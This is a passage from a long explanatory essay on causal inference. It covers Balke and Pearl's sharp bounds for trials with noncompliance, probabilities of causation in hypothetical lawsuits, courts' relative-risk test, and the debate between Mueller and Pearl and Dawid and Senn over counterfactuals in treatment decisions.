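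Robins and Manski's bounds miss this because they use only part of what randomisation implies, namely that the two groups have equal shares of people who would improve if treated and equal shares who would improve if untreated. For an effect of 0.10, 45% of each group would have to improve if untreated. In the control group these would all be people whom the treatment harms, and in the treatment group they would all be people who improve either way. The totals would match, but the mix of response types would differ between the groups, which randomisation rules out in a large trial.

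Balke and Pearl admit that a population like this would be very unusual. More generally, according to Swanson and colleagues, the two sets of bounds differ only when the data contain evidence of defiers. In such data, the effect of assignment can also be a misleading guide to the effect of treatment. In another of Balke and Pearl's examples, assignment raises the improvement rate by 0.92, yet the effect of the treatment is between 0.68 and 0.72. In this example, 12% of people are defiers whom the treatment harms. They improve when assigned to the treatment because they then don't take it, which makes the treatment look more effective than it is when the two assigned groups are compared.

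### Data that refute the diagram

If the linear program has no solution, the diagram must be wrong. Suppose 70% of the placebo group do not take the drug and do not improve, while 40% of the drug group do not take the drug but improve. If assignment affects improvement only through the drug, each person's outcome without the drug is the same in either group. Then at least 70% of the population would not improve without the drug and at least 40% would, which is impossible because these shares add up to 110%.

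There are four inequalities of this kind:

- a₀ + b₁ ≤ 1
- a₁ + b₀ ≤ 1
- c₀ + d₁ ≤ 1
- c₁ + d₀ ≤ 1

Balke and Pearl prove that data satisfying all four inequalities always fit some set of sixteen shares, so no further test is possible with these three variables alone. The diagram can still be wrong when the data pass, since a modest direct effect of assignment need not violate any of the inequalities. If the data violate one, the bounds are also invalid, as *Causal Bounds and Instruments* (2012) points out. If assignment was properly randomised, the likely cause of the violation is an effect of assignment that bypasses the treatment.

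In the cholesterol trial, three of the sums are below 0.5, but a₀ + b₁ is 0.919 + 0.073 = 0.992, just under the limit of 1. With 337 subjects, the data could easily pass the test by chance even if the true probabilities slightly violate it. The gap of 0.008, discussed again below, is also the share of compliers who improved on the placebo.

### Ruling out defiers, and the effect among compliers

Defiers are often implausible. In a blinded trial people do not know which assignment they would be defying, and in the cholesterol trial the placebo group could not get the drug. Assuming there are no defiers is a monotonicity assumption about the effect of assignment on taking the drug. Balke and Pearl prove that this assumption never tightens the bounds. If the data are compatible with a population without defiers, the sharp bounds already equal Robins and Manski's; otherwise, the assumption is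 false.

Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin showed that assuming there are no defiers does identify a different quantity, the average effect among compliers. Never-takers and always-takers make the same choice about the drug whichever group they are assigned to, so any difference between the groups comes from the compliers. In the trial the difference is 0.465 and compliers make up 0.612 of the population, so the effect among them is 0.465 / 0.612 = 0.760.

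That number applies to everyone only if the drug would work equally well for never-takers. If a sensitive stomach stops people from taking the drug and also changes how it works in them, there's no reason to expect this. Swanson and colleagues add that we generally can't tell who is a complier, so the number has limited use in decisions about a whole population. Balke and Pearl mention the opposite concern, that patients in ordinary practice may comply no better than in the trial, but they expect compliance to improve once a drug has proved effective.

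The figure can also depend heavily on assuming there are no defiers. Swanson and colleagues reanalyse a 2008 lottery in Oregon that gave some low-income adults the chance to enrol in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The average effect of coverage on the probability of an emergency department visit was between −0.287 and 0.452. If there were no defiers, coverage made visits more likely among compliers. But the data were compatible with up to 14.7% defiers, and just 1.3% was enough to make the direction of that effect uncertain.

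The interval would be narrower if the effect of the drug itself were monotonic, meaning that cholestyramine never prevents an improvement. The worst case for never-takers would then be no effect, and the lower bound would rise from 0.392 to 0.465.

### Sampling error

Balke and Pearl treat the observed frequencies as exact. If about half of the 337 subjects were in each group, the lower bound of 0.392 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so a cautious lower bound would be closer to 0.3. The lower bound is also the largest of several noisy estimates, and the largest tends to be one that chance has pushed up. The upper bound is the smallest of several and tends to be too low, so intervals computed from small samples tend to be too narrow.

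Chickering and Pearl (1996) offer a Bayesian alternative in *A Clinician's Tool for Analyzing Non-compliance*. The investigator supplies prior probabilities for the sizes of the subpopulations, and a program combines them with the data. This method accounts for finite samples, but the choice among effects inside the sharp bounds depends on the prior, however many subjects there are.

### Partial doses

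The 50-unit cutoff is a more serious weakness. Someone in the drug group who consumed 40 units counts as not having taken the drug, although 40 units may well lower cholesterol. The same person in the placebo group would have consumed none of the drug. If 40 units do lower cholesterol, assignment affects improvement even among people recorded as "not taken", which breaks the exclusion restriction.

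There are signs that this happened. According to *The effect of poor compliance and treatment side effects on sample size*, noncompliers on the drug in the Lipid Research Clinics trial still had 35.2% of the cholesterol reduction of compliers. Another sign is that the data only narrowly passed the test above. Taken literally, the 337 records imply that without the drug, 19% of never-takers would improve but only 1% of compliers would. It seems more likely that some of the supposed never-takers took a fair amount of the drug and that it worked, although the 19% amounts to only about a dozen people.

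This undermines the estimated effect among compliers more than it undermines the bounds. If 8.1% of never-takers would improve without any drug, the same as in the placebo group as a whole, the effect among compliers is about 0.69 instead of 0.76. The two expressions that set the bounds, d₁ + a₀ − 1 and 1 − b₀ − c₁, do not involve the people recorded as "not taken" in the drug group. The interval from 0.392 to 0.780 therefore still holds for comparing no drug with more than 50 units, whatever the effect of smaller doses, but it does require all doses above 50 units to have the same effect.

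Balke and Pearl recognise that this last requirement can lead to bad policy. Suppose people take zero, one or two units of a treatment, and an analyst records both one and two units as "taken". If one unit helps and two units harm, but few people take two, the lower bound may be positive. Giving everyone two units would still hurt them.

They reply by comparing two specific doses and assuming nothing about the others. For cholestyramine they choose zero and a narrow window of 87 to 101 units, near the maximum, and put every other dose into a third category. This gives nine compliance types but still only four response types, because the program uses no information about how people in the third category responded. The linear program therefore has 36 unknown shares. The only assumption about doses is that a person would respond the same way anywhere within the window, which is reasonable if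 the window is small compared with its distance from zero.

Improvement is now defined as a fall of at least 38 units. In the drug group, 39.4% consumed a dose within the window, and 29.1% both did so and improved. In the placebo group, 2.9% improved. The average effect of the high dose is therefore between 0.262 and 0.868. The interval is now wider, at 0.606, which is the proportion of the drug group outside the window, but it refers to a dose that a doctor could prescribe. Balke and Pearl also tried windows at lower doses, but none gave a higher lower bound. In *Causal Inference in a Placebo-Controlled Clinical Trial with Binary Outcome*, Goetghebeur and Molenberghs (1996) instead use data from the same trial to fit a statistical model with several ordered levels of compliance.

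Narrow windows do not prevent every violation of the exclusion restriction. Side effects reduced compliance in the drug group. The model allows for this, because a person's compliance type includes whether they would stop taking a drug that upset their stomach. But if people also inferred from side effects which group they were in, and changed their diet as a result, assignment would affect their cholesterol through diet as well as through the drug.

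### Symbolic bounds since then

Balke wrote a program that reads the constraints and the quantity of interest from a text file and prints the list of expressions. *A General Method for Deriving Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects* (2020) generalizes this into an algorithm that starts from a causal diagram, and describes a class of problems that are always linear. *Causal bounds for outcome-dependent sampling in observational studies* (2020) applies the same technique to studies where the outcome affects who enters the sample, and *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020) applies it to trials with partly observed data. The eight expressions are available in MRCIEU's R package *bpbounds*. *IV-ICL* (2026), which uses a neural network to estimate bounds from a dataset, states the bounds separately for each combination of background characteristics.

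Finer measurements of the outcome make the formulas much longer. Boushehrian and colleagues prove that researchers cannot avoid this, as some had hoped, by deriving bounds from general laws of probability instead of listing corners. In any sharp formula for the average effect, the number of expressions grows exponentially with the number of values the outcome can take, and so does the number of inequalities in any complete list of testable ones. When the assignment has two values, their software generates all of them in milliseconds, even for outcomes with many values. With continuous variables, they note, the diagram alone implies no testable constraint, so data like the cholesterol trial's could refute it only after someone cuts the doses into categories or adds further assumptions.

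## A product liability suit, and the probability that the product caused the injury

The cholesterol trial put bounds on a drug's average effect, but a court has to decide whether a product injured a particular plaintiff. Balke and Pearl invented a lawsuit to show how much the two answers can differ, and chose the numbers to make the contrast as sharp as possible.

The marketer of an antacid called PeptAid mails free samples to a random 10% of the households in a city. Researchers then record whether each resident received a sample, took PeptAid, and developed a peptic ulcer in the following month.

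| | No sample | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Did not take PeptAid, no ulcer | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Did not take PeptAid, ulcer | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Took PeptAid, no ulcer | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Took PeptAid, ulcer | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Mr. Smith received a sample, took it and developed an ulcer. He sues both the producer and the marketer. The figures look bad for them. Ulcers developed in 50% of the people who took PeptAid and 26% of those who did not. They were also much more common among people who received a sample (81%) than among the rest (36%).

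The defence replies that stomach pain leads people to take antacids and is also an early sign of an ulcer. This is confounding, but the random mailing offers a way around it, because the sample plays the same role as assignment in the cholesterol trial. The same linear program puts the average effect of taking PeptAid between −0.23 and −0.15, so on average it prevents ulcers. (Robins and Manski's bounds, which run from −0.36 to 0.01, would have left even the direction of the effect open.)

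Mr. Smith's lawyer answers that this average covers the whole city, while Mr. Smith belongs to a small group who received the sample, took it and fell ill. Without PeptAid, he would have had at most a 7% chance of an ulcer.

### Where the 7% comes from

The calculation uses only two cells of the table and the number of people like Mr. Smith. Since the mailing was random, the 0.32 at the top left means 32% of all residents would go without PeptAid and stay healthy if they received no sample. Likewise, 67% would leave a sample untouched and develop an ulcer. Nobody belongs to both groups, assuming a sample affects ulcers only through the PeptAid in it, so together they make up 99% of the city.

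Residents who would take a sample and then develop an ulcer, as Mr. Smith did, make up 14%. None of them is among the 67% who would leave it untouched, and only 1% of residents are outside both groups. So at least 13 of these 14 percentage points come from the first group, who would have stayed healthy without a sample. The probability that Mr. Smith would have had an ulcer anyway is at most

(1 − 0.32 − 0.67) / 0.14 ≈ 0.07.

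This limit holds for the claim against the marketer (no sample) and for the claim against the producer (no PeptAid).

The same two cells would support the producer's defense in another case. If a woman received no sample, she might buy PeptAid herself and develop an ulcer, as 32% of residents would. She is not among those who go without PeptAid when they receive no sample, so she almost certainly belongs to the 67% who get ulcers without it. The probability that PeptAid caused her ulcer is at most 0.01/0.32, or about 3%. She and Mr. Smith took the same product and suffered the same injury, but the probabilities differ because how each came to take it is evidence about their exogenous traits.

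Both results depend on the two cells adding up to almost exactly 1. If the 0.67 were 0.63, the limit for Mr. Smith would be 36% instead of 7%, so a real court would need a very large survey.

### How a protective drug can injure the plaintiff

Balke and Pearl also bound the share of each combination of compliance type and response type. Four combinations account for nearly everyone.

| Takes PeptAid | Develops an ulcer | Share of residents |
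|---|---|---|
| Only with a sample | Never | 16–17% |
| Only with a sample | Only after taking PeptAid | 13–14% |
| Only without a sample | Only if they do not take PeptAid | 31–32% |
| Only without a sample | Either way | 31–32% |

Most of the remaining residents would not take PeptAid in either case. PeptAid causes ulcers in about 14% of residents and prevents them in about 32%, so it is protective on average. But the people it protects stop taking it when a sample arrives. Nearly everyone who takes a sample and then falls ill is therefore someone whom PeptAid harms.

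It is hard to believe that almost two thirds of a city would take an antacid only if nobody sent it to them, and Balke and Pearl call the story peculiar. In their ending, the judge rules for Mr. Smith, and the company withdraws PeptAid and starts research into who is vulnerable to it. The research makes sense, but the withdrawal seems a mistake if these figures are right, since PeptAid prevents more ulcers than it causes.

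### Necessity, sufficiency, and both

In *Probabilities of causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) study three quantities that Pearl defined a year earlier. Each concerns a cause and an effect that are either present or absent, here an exposure and an injury.

- The probability of necessity is the probability that an exposed and injured person would have escaped the injury without the exposure.
- The probability of sufficiency is the probability that an unexposed and uninjured person would have suffered the injury if exposed.
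- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the probability that a person picked at random would suffer the injury if exposed and escape it otherwise.

Mr. Smith's probability of necessity is at least 93%. The question about Bob, who stayed at home when Ann did, was about a probability of sufficiency. The third quantity is simply the share of one response type, which in the party example was "follows Ann". People of that type are either exposed and injured or unexposed and uninjured, so the three are connected:

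PNS = P(exposed, injured) × PN + P(unexposed, uninjured) × PS,

where PN, PS and PNS are the usual abbreviations.

A lawsuit usually depends on necessity, because the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the defendant's action. Explanations often require sufficiency too. When a struck match starts a fire, the match and the oxygen in the room are both necessary. Tian and Pearl point out that people cite the match as the explanation because striking one in a room will usually start a fire, while adding oxygen to a room where nobody strikes a match usually will not. A shot from 1,000 metres, however, rarely kills anyone, so its probability of sufficiency is low, but if it does kill someone, the shooter is plainly to blame.

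The legal standard combines a probability ("more probable than not") with the assumption that there is a definite fact about what would have happened ("but for"). A structural causal model can represent both.

### Combining a trial with observational data

When a plaintiff chose to take a drug, combining a randomised trial with observational data often limits the plaintiff's probability of necessity, though neither source does so alone. The trial isn't enough because people who choose the drug may differ from everyone else, and observational data aren't enough because they don't show how those people would have fared without it.

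Let r₁ and r₀ be the trial's injury rates with and without the exposure. In the observational data, let i₁ and w₁ be the shares of people who are exposed and injured, and exposed and well. Let i₀ and w₀ be the corresponding shares for the unexposed.

If nobody were exposed, a share r₀ of the population would be injured. In the observational data, i₀ of these are people who avoid the exposure. The remaining r₀ − i₀ are people who choose the exposure but would be injured without it. In the worst case for the plaintiff, all of them are also injured with it, so they make up r₀ − i₀ of the i₁ exposed and injured people. The rest of i₁ were injured because of the exposure. This gives the lower bound on the probability of necessity, and counting the uninjured in the same way gives the upper bound.

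| | Lower bound: the largest of | Upper bound: the smallest of |
|---|---|---|
| PN | 0; (i₁ + i₀ − r₀)/i₁ | 1; (1 − r₀ − w₀)/i₁ |
| PS | 0; (r₁ − i₁ − i₀)/w₀ | 1; (r₁ − i₁)/w₀ |
| PNS | 0; r₁ − r₀; i₁ + i₀ − r₀; r₁ − i₁ − i₀ | r₁; 1 − r₀; i₁ + w₀; r₁ − r₀ + w₁ + i₀ |

Tian and Pearl obtained these formulas with Balke's linear-programming software, and the bounds are sharp. They hold without assumptions about confounding or the mechanism, but they require that both studies sample the same population and that a dose has the same effect whether a person chose it or an experimenter assigned it.

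### Two studies that together prove causation

Tian and Pearl apply the formulas to a fictitious Mr. A, who took a drug to relieve a symptom and died. The table gives deaths per thousand people.

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 16 | 14 |
| Observational study, equal numbers of users and non-users | 2 | 28 |

Both studies seem to favour the manufacturer. The trial shows only two extra deaths per thousand, and in the observational study the death rate was much lower among people who took the drug. The manufacturer also argues that the observational data are biased, since patients chose for themselves whether to take the drug, and that talk of what would have happened to Mr. A is metaphysics.

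The bias settles the case. Non-users make up half of the observational study, so the 28 deaths per thousand among them are 14 per thousand of all patients. According to the trial, 14 per thousand would die if nobody took the drug. The non-users already account for all of these deaths, so every user who died, including Mr. A, would have survived without the drug. The formula gives the probability of necessity as (0.001 + 0.014 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1.

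Evidently, terminally ill patients avoid this drug, which makes it look safe in the observational study. The trial gave the drug to patients of every kind, so its results average the people the drug killed with patients who would have died anyway.

Tian and Pearl say that they contrived the numbers and that the certainty holds only "barring sample errors", but the example is more fragile than that suggests. If there had been 15 deaths per thousand without the drug in the trial instead of 14, the probability of necessity could have been anywhere from 0 to 1. If there had been 13, the two studies would contradict each other, because the non-users alone would account for more deaths than the trial result permits. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, a difference of one death could easily occur by chance.

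### Narrowing the bounds with more information

Bounds from real data are rarely so tight, but measuring other variables can narrow them. Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, calculate the bounds separately for each group, such as each age group, and then average them. The averaged interval is never wider than the original and is often narrower, because the expression in the table that gives the tightest bound may differ between groups. The variable that defines the groups need not be a confounder.

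Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, address cases where the researcher knows less. A researcher may know that several traits are not effects of the treatment without knowing how they relate to one another, and may have data on each trait only separately. Xie and Li add each such piece of information to the linear program as a constraint. In simulations with six traits, the bounds on the probability of necessity and sufficiency had an average width of 0.40 with Tian and Pearl's formulas and 0.32 with the best single trait for each of the lower and upper bounds. Using all six traits narrowed the bounds only slightly further.

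The method can also use an intermediate variable, like Ann's text message to Bob. With one confounder and one intermediate variable, the average width of the interval fell from 0.28 to 0.23. But the constraints then multiply unknowns together, so the program is no longer linear and a solver may stop at a solution that is only locally the best. If it does, the reported interval will be too narrow, and the true answer might lie outside it.

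*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (Shu, Wang and Li, 2025) gives explicit formulas for causes and effects that can take any finite number of values, rather than only being present or absent. One example considers how many patients with high blood pressure would do well on a first treatment, badly on a second and moderately on a third. In a trial, 77% did well on the first, 90% badly on the second and 74% moderately on the third. Based on these rates alone, the share of patients with all three responses could be as low as 41%.

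Observational data on 900 patients who chose their own treatment raise that figure. Of these, 483 (53.7%) chose the third treatment and did moderately. At most a few of them might lack one of the other two responses. The trial implies that 23% of all patients would not do well on the first treatment. Patients who chose it and did not do well make up 22.1%, so the remaining 0.9% are patients who chose another treatment. The same subtraction for the second treatment gives 1.9%. So at least 53.7 − 0.9 − 1.9 = 50.9% of patients have all three responses. The upper bound is 58.8%, the share of observed patients whose result matched the pattern for the treatment they chose.

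An earlier formula by Li and Pearl gave a lower bound of 42.8% here, too low to show that these patients are a majority. But such gains are unusual. In simulations with three treatments and three outcomes, the new formulas narrowed the bounds in about 17% of cases, and the average width fell only from 0.169 to 0.166. Shu and colleagues prove that the formulas are valid for any number of values, but they have checked whether the bounds are sharp only for three or four values, where they are.

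### Monotonicity and the excess risk ratio

Monotonicity means that the exposure never prevents the injury, so everyone who would be injured without it would also be injured with it. Under this assumption, the bounds become single values. The probability of necessity equals its lower bound, which was the worst case for the plaintiff in the earlier calculation. The probability of sufficiency also equals its lower bound, and the probability of necessity and sufficiency equals r₁ − r₀, like the 30% in the hypothetical drug trial.

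Trial and population data together can refute monotonicity. If a drug never prevents death, the death rate in a population where only some people take it must lie between the trial's two rates. The data in Mr. A's case are consistent with this, because the population's rate is 15 deaths per thousand and the trial's rates are 14 and 16.

If there is also no confounding, the probability of necessity reduces to a formula that epidemiologists have long used:

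PN = 1 − 1/RR,

where RR is the relative risk, the injury rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. The right-hand side is the excess risk ratio. It exceeds one half exactly when the relative risk exceeds 2, and courts have adopted this as a test of "more probable than not". *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a lawyer's collection of rulings, quotes two American decisions from 1982 on people who developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. Both treated a relative risk of 2 as the point at which the vaccine became the probable cause.

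If there is no confounding but monotonicity is not assumed, the excess risk ratio is only a lower bound on the probability of causation. A relative risk above 2 still implies a probability above one half, but a relative risk of 1.5 implies only that the probability is at least one third. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, also concludes that a relative risk below 2 does not by itself establish whether causation is more likely than not.

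Confounding can push the ratio in either direction. Tian and Pearl show that under monotonicity one can correct it by adding

(injury rate among the unexposed − r₀) / i₁.

For Mr. A's drug, the excess risk ratio in the observational data is 1 − 28/2 = −13, which cannot be a probability. The correction is (0.028 − 0.014)/0.001 = 14, and the sum is 1, as before. Because the correction divides by i₁, slight confounding can cause a large error when few people are both exposed and injured. Using the trial's rates instead also gives the wrong answer, 1 − 14/16 = 12.5%.

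The PeptAid case violates both assumptions. The relative risk among people who took PeptAid is about 1.9, which gives an excess risk ratio of 47%. Under the courts' test, Mr. Smith and the woman who bought her own PeptAid would both lose by the same narrow margin. The true probability that PeptAid caused the injury is at least 93% in his case and at most 3% in hers.

The statisticians Freedman and Stark raised a different objection, that population data cannot account for everything specific to a plaintiff. Tian and Pearl reply that requiring this would, taken to the extreme, reduce every probability of causation to 0 or 1, because someone who knew all the relevant details would know the answer. They interpret the legal standard as requiring the use of the most specific features for which reliable data exist. The probability of necessity at least accounts for two such features, the exposure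 and the injury.

### Injuries that would have happened later

Even with monotonicity and no confounding, the courts' test can fail because of timing. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, distinguish two ways an exposure can be responsible for a case of disease. An excess case would not have occurred during the study period without the exposure. An etiologic case is any case to which the exposure contributed, including one that would have occurred within the period anyway, but later.

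They imagine soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, 24 of whom develop leukaemia within 20 years. Six of these cases occur in the last five years, and none in the first five. Perhaps the radiation caused mutations that led to leukaemia in six soldiers and had no effect on the other 18. Or perhaps it brought every case forward by five years. It would then have contributed to all 24 cases, though only the last six would have fallen outside the 20-year period without it. Either way there are six excess cases, so a perfect comparison group would give an excess risk ratio of 25%. But the probability that radiation contributed to a given soldier's leukaemia is 25% on the first account and 100% on the second.

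Using the rate of illness over time instead of the proportion who fall ill does not help. In another of Greenland and Robins's examples, people die at a constant rate, and an exposure halves everyone's remaining life. This doubles the death rate, so the ratio of rates is exactly 2 and the calculation gives 50%, even though the exposure shortened every life.

According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts also count an exposure as a cause if it made the injury happen earlier. The probability of necessity can cover such cases if we define the injury as "leukaemia by the date of diagnosis" instead of "leukaemia within 20 years". The estimate would still depend on how radiation causes leukaemia, which we can't learn from the case counts.

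Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, says that experts equate the attributable fraction with the probability of causation so often that the error has entered precedents and legislation. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* argues that a relative risk above 2 is not necessary to prove causation, except under restrictive biological assumptions. When the exposure is never protective and there is no confounding, the error always disfavors the plaintiff by understating the probability of causation, because every excess case is also an etiologic case, meaning one the exposure helped cause.

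Even a correct probability of causation doesn't measure how much time the plaintiff lost. Greenland and Robins give the example of a soldier killed by machine-gun fire ten seconds before a shell that would have killed him explodes in his trench. The bullet certainly caused his death, whether he lost ten seconds of life or 70 years.

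## One patient's treatment, and whether unobservable counterfactuals should guide it

A court asks what a product did to someone who is already ill, while a doctor must choose a treatment before knowing how the patient will respond. In *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), Mueller and Pearl argue that the doctor should use the same kind of calculation as the court. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023).

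### A drug with the same average effect in men and women

Mueller and Pearl imagine a drug for a deadly disease. A randomised trial tests it in men and women separately. A survey then follows patients who decide for themselves whether to take it.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: survived with the drug | 49% | 48.9% |
| Trial: survived without it | 21% | 21% |
| Survey: chose the drug | 70% | 70% |
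| Survey: survived among those who took it | 70% | 27% |
| Survey: survived among those who refused it | 70% | 70% |

In the trial, the drug raises survival by 28 percentage points in both sexes, but the survey shows a difference between them. When men choose for themselves, 70% survive, although only 49% would survive if they all took the drug and 21% if none did. If the drug never killed anyone (monotonicity), the survival rate among men choosing for themselves would lie between 21% and 49%, so the drug must kill some men.

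Here the bounds from the lawsuit shrink to single values, so they give the exact shares of patients the drug saves and kills. Men who refuse the drug and survive make up 21% of all men (70% of 30%). The trial shows that only 21% of men would survive without the drug, so none of the men who take it would have survived otherwise. Men who take the drug and survive make up 49% of all men. That is everyone who would survive with the drug, so the 21% who refused it and lived would have died if they had taken it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%, and the other 30% die either way. The same reasoning shows that it saves 28% of women and kills none.

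Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, whereas a man faces a real decision. They suggest looking for a marker, such as a gene, that identifies the men the drug would kill. If doctors withheld the drug from those men, 70% of all men would survive.

Mueller and Pearl also want to redefine the number of patients one must treat to prevent one death, a statistic doctors often use. Trialists usually calculate it by dividing 1 by the average effect, which gives about 3.6 for both sexes. Mueller and Pearl argue that "prevent" is a counterfactual word, so one should divide 1 by the share of patients whom the drug saves. This gives about 2 for men and leaves the figure for women unchanged.

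Mueller and Pearl call the example an extreme case. The men's figures are at the edge of what is possible. If 48% had survived with the drug in the trial, the two sources would contradict each other, because 49% of men chose the drug and survived. Real samples from such a population would contradict each other more often than not.

Mueller and Pearl also acknowledge that clinicians rarely assume a drug works the same whether patients chose it or a trial assigned it, because taking part in a study creates fears and expectations, and trials recruit patients by strict health criteria. Dawid and Senn also have doubts about combining the two kinds of data.

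### When counting harm changes the decision

According to Dawid and Senn, a decision needs only the expected outcome of each option. If doctors know only that a patient is a man, he has a 49% chance of surviving with the drug and a 21% chance without it, so he should take it. It makes no difference whether the 21% who would survive without the drug are among the 49% who would survive with it.

The two approaches can disagree if a death the drug causes counts for more than a death it prevents. The table shows the result per 100 patients if, for example, a death caused counts three times as much as a death prevented.

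| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors if all take the drug | 49 | 49 |
| Survivors if none take it | 21 | 21 |
| People the drug saves | 28 | 49 |
| People the drug kills | 0 | 21 |
| Decision by expected survival | Treat | Treat |
| Number saved minus three times number killed | 28 | −14 |
| Decision by this weighted score | Do treat | Do not treat |

For men, following the weighted score leads to 28 more deaths per 100. With equal weights, the score is the average effect, so the two rules always agree. In this example they disagree once a death the drug causes counts for more than about 2.3 deaths it prevents (49 divided by 21). Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, argue more generally that when the outcome is death, the best policy by the counterfactual standard will usually lead to more deaths than the best policy by expected outcomes.

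Mueller and Pearl defend unequal weights with a simpler example. In a trial, 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may affect nobody's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Suppose it also relieves pain. Mueller and Pearl expect everyone to welcome the drug in the first case, but think the second would scare away people who do not urgently need pain relief. Yet in both cases a patient's chance of dying is 10%, with or without the drug, so someone who cares only about survival and pain should take it either way.

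They add that a person whose relative recovered on the drug may feel safe from its harms, and would then want the drug only if it also saves people. This is a better reason to care which case is true. But the belief matters because it changes that person's own chances of survival, and the expected-outcome rule already accounts for that.

Mueller and Pearl's own figures imply that, in the survey, every man the drug would save took it and every man it would kill refused it. Letting men choose therefore achieves the 70% survival that Mueller and Pearl hoped to get from a marker, and both rules recommend letting them choose. But only about 40% of women survive if they choose for themselves, compared with 49% if they all take the drug.

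Mueller and Pearl strongly object to the idea that a rational decision maker might ignore counterfactuals. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) analyse Mueller and Pearl's examples and conclude that people who accept counterfactuals and those who reject them will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

### Fixed responses and the charge of fatalism

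Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, argued that counterfactuals are "unnecessary and potentially misleading" for inferring the likely effects of a treatment. Nobody can observe one patient's outcomes both with and without treatment, so assumptions about how the two outcomes are related are untestable, and Dawid argued that conclusions should not depend on them. Dawid's alternative, as Wang and colleagues describe it, expresses causal assumptions as independences among decisions, observations and consequences. In a 2020 talk, *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is*, Dawid suggested renaming causal inference "assisted decision making".

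Dawid also objects that response types are fatalistic. Sorting men into those whom the drug would save and those whom it would kill assumes that each man's outcome under either treatment is settled in advance. The philosopher Hanti Lin traces this assumption to the logical principle that a patient either would be cured if treated or would not be cured if treated. Dawid argues that in an indeterministic world there may be no such fact, because the treated patient might or might not be cured. *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), a blog post about a talk at the American Causal Inference Conference, endorses Spiegelman's similar criticism that potential outcomes are deterministic while real outcomes are stochastic.

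Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, concedes that response types look "horridly fatalistic" if the exogenous variable stands for a person's identity. Pearl instead takes the variable to include every condition that might affect the person's response, before or after the treatment. An infection that a patient catches a week later, for instance, is part of the variable, although nobody could have known about it on the day of treatment. The probabilities then represent ignorance of these conditions.

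Pearl argues that counterfactuals are testable, using the example of whether a person's headache went away because they took an aspirin. He proposes following people through several headaches. If aspirin worked for someone once, that person should be more likely than average to benefit next time, provided that people's characteristics stay the same.

These two replies are hard to reconcile. Pearl avoids fatalism by letting the exogenous variable include temporary circumstances, but repeated headaches can reveal a person's response type only if those circumstances do not change that type. The test also cannot work when the outcome is death.

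Pearl also argues against Dawid that depending on an untestable assumption is harmless if the resulting conclusions have no practical consequences, and that if they do have consequences, these will test the assumption. Mueller and Pearl's drug is a counterexample to the second claim. Suppose doctors had only the trial in men, which is consistent with the drug killing anywhere from 0 to 21% of them. A doctor who gives these deaths three times the weight of lives saved should treat men if the share killed is below 14% and leave them untreated if it is above. But 49% of the men will survive if treated and 21% if untreated, whatever the share is, so the doctor can't learn it from the outcome.

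A more modest defence is that sharp bounds add nothing to what the data and the diagram imply. This defence works well for the men, even if survival is partly a matter of chance. The combined data imply that men who chose the drug had no chance of surviving without it, so it saved every survivor among them. They also imply that men who refused the drug had no chance of surviving with it. But these conclusions depend on both chances being exactly zero. In most real cases an interval would remain, and someone who believes in strict chance could deny that the interval contains a true value.

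*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) accepts Dawid's premise but draws a different conclusion. It treats the choice of counterfactual assumption as arbitrary and unfalsifiable, and separates that choice from the effects of interventions, which experiments can usually test. An analyst can then try several counterfactual assumptions without changing any predictions about interventions.

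### Harm in ethics and law

Doctors learn to do no harm, and many people think it is worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one. Mueller and Pearl cite a method by Li and Pearl that lets a decision maker assign a separate value to each of the four response types. Sarvet and Stensrud question whether this matches prevailing medical ethics and legal practice. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), a reply to Dawid and Senn, gives axioms for preferences that depend on counterfactual outcomes and argues that statisticians should not prescribe what people value, since their values may reflect ethics or law.

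That seems right, but it gives the patient little reason to refuse the drug. A man who refuses it because it might kill him raises his chance of dying from 51% to 79%. The distinction between killing and failing to save matters more to a doctor or regulator, who decides for other people. Even they would have to justify withholding the drug to men, since 28 more in every 100 would die without it.

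Lawsuits are different because the court must decide what caused an injury that has already happened. Dawid's 2000 argument was about the likely effects of treatments. According to Pearl, Dawid thinks it is valid and important to ask whether aspirin cured a past headache. Dawid has also worked with Monica Musio on bounds for the probability of necessity, the quantity at issue in Mr. Smith's suit. So one can reject Mueller and Pearl's advice to doctors and still use their kind of calculation in court.

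### Which counterfactuals an experiment can measure

Pearl's side had also accepted that some counterfactuals cannot be tested by experiment. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) points out that researchers cannot both treat and not treat the same person. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) show that this limit rules out fewer measurements than people had assumed.

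They build on a procedure called counterfactual randomisation, in which the experimenter records what a person would naturally choose and then randomises what the person gets. In the drug example, researchers would ask patients whether they want the drug and then toss a coin. Men who want it but do not get it show how the men who normally take the drug would have fared without it. An ordinary trial mixes these men with everyone else. If stated wishes match actual choices, Mueller and Pearl's figures imply the following survival rates:

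| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men who want it | 70% | 0% |
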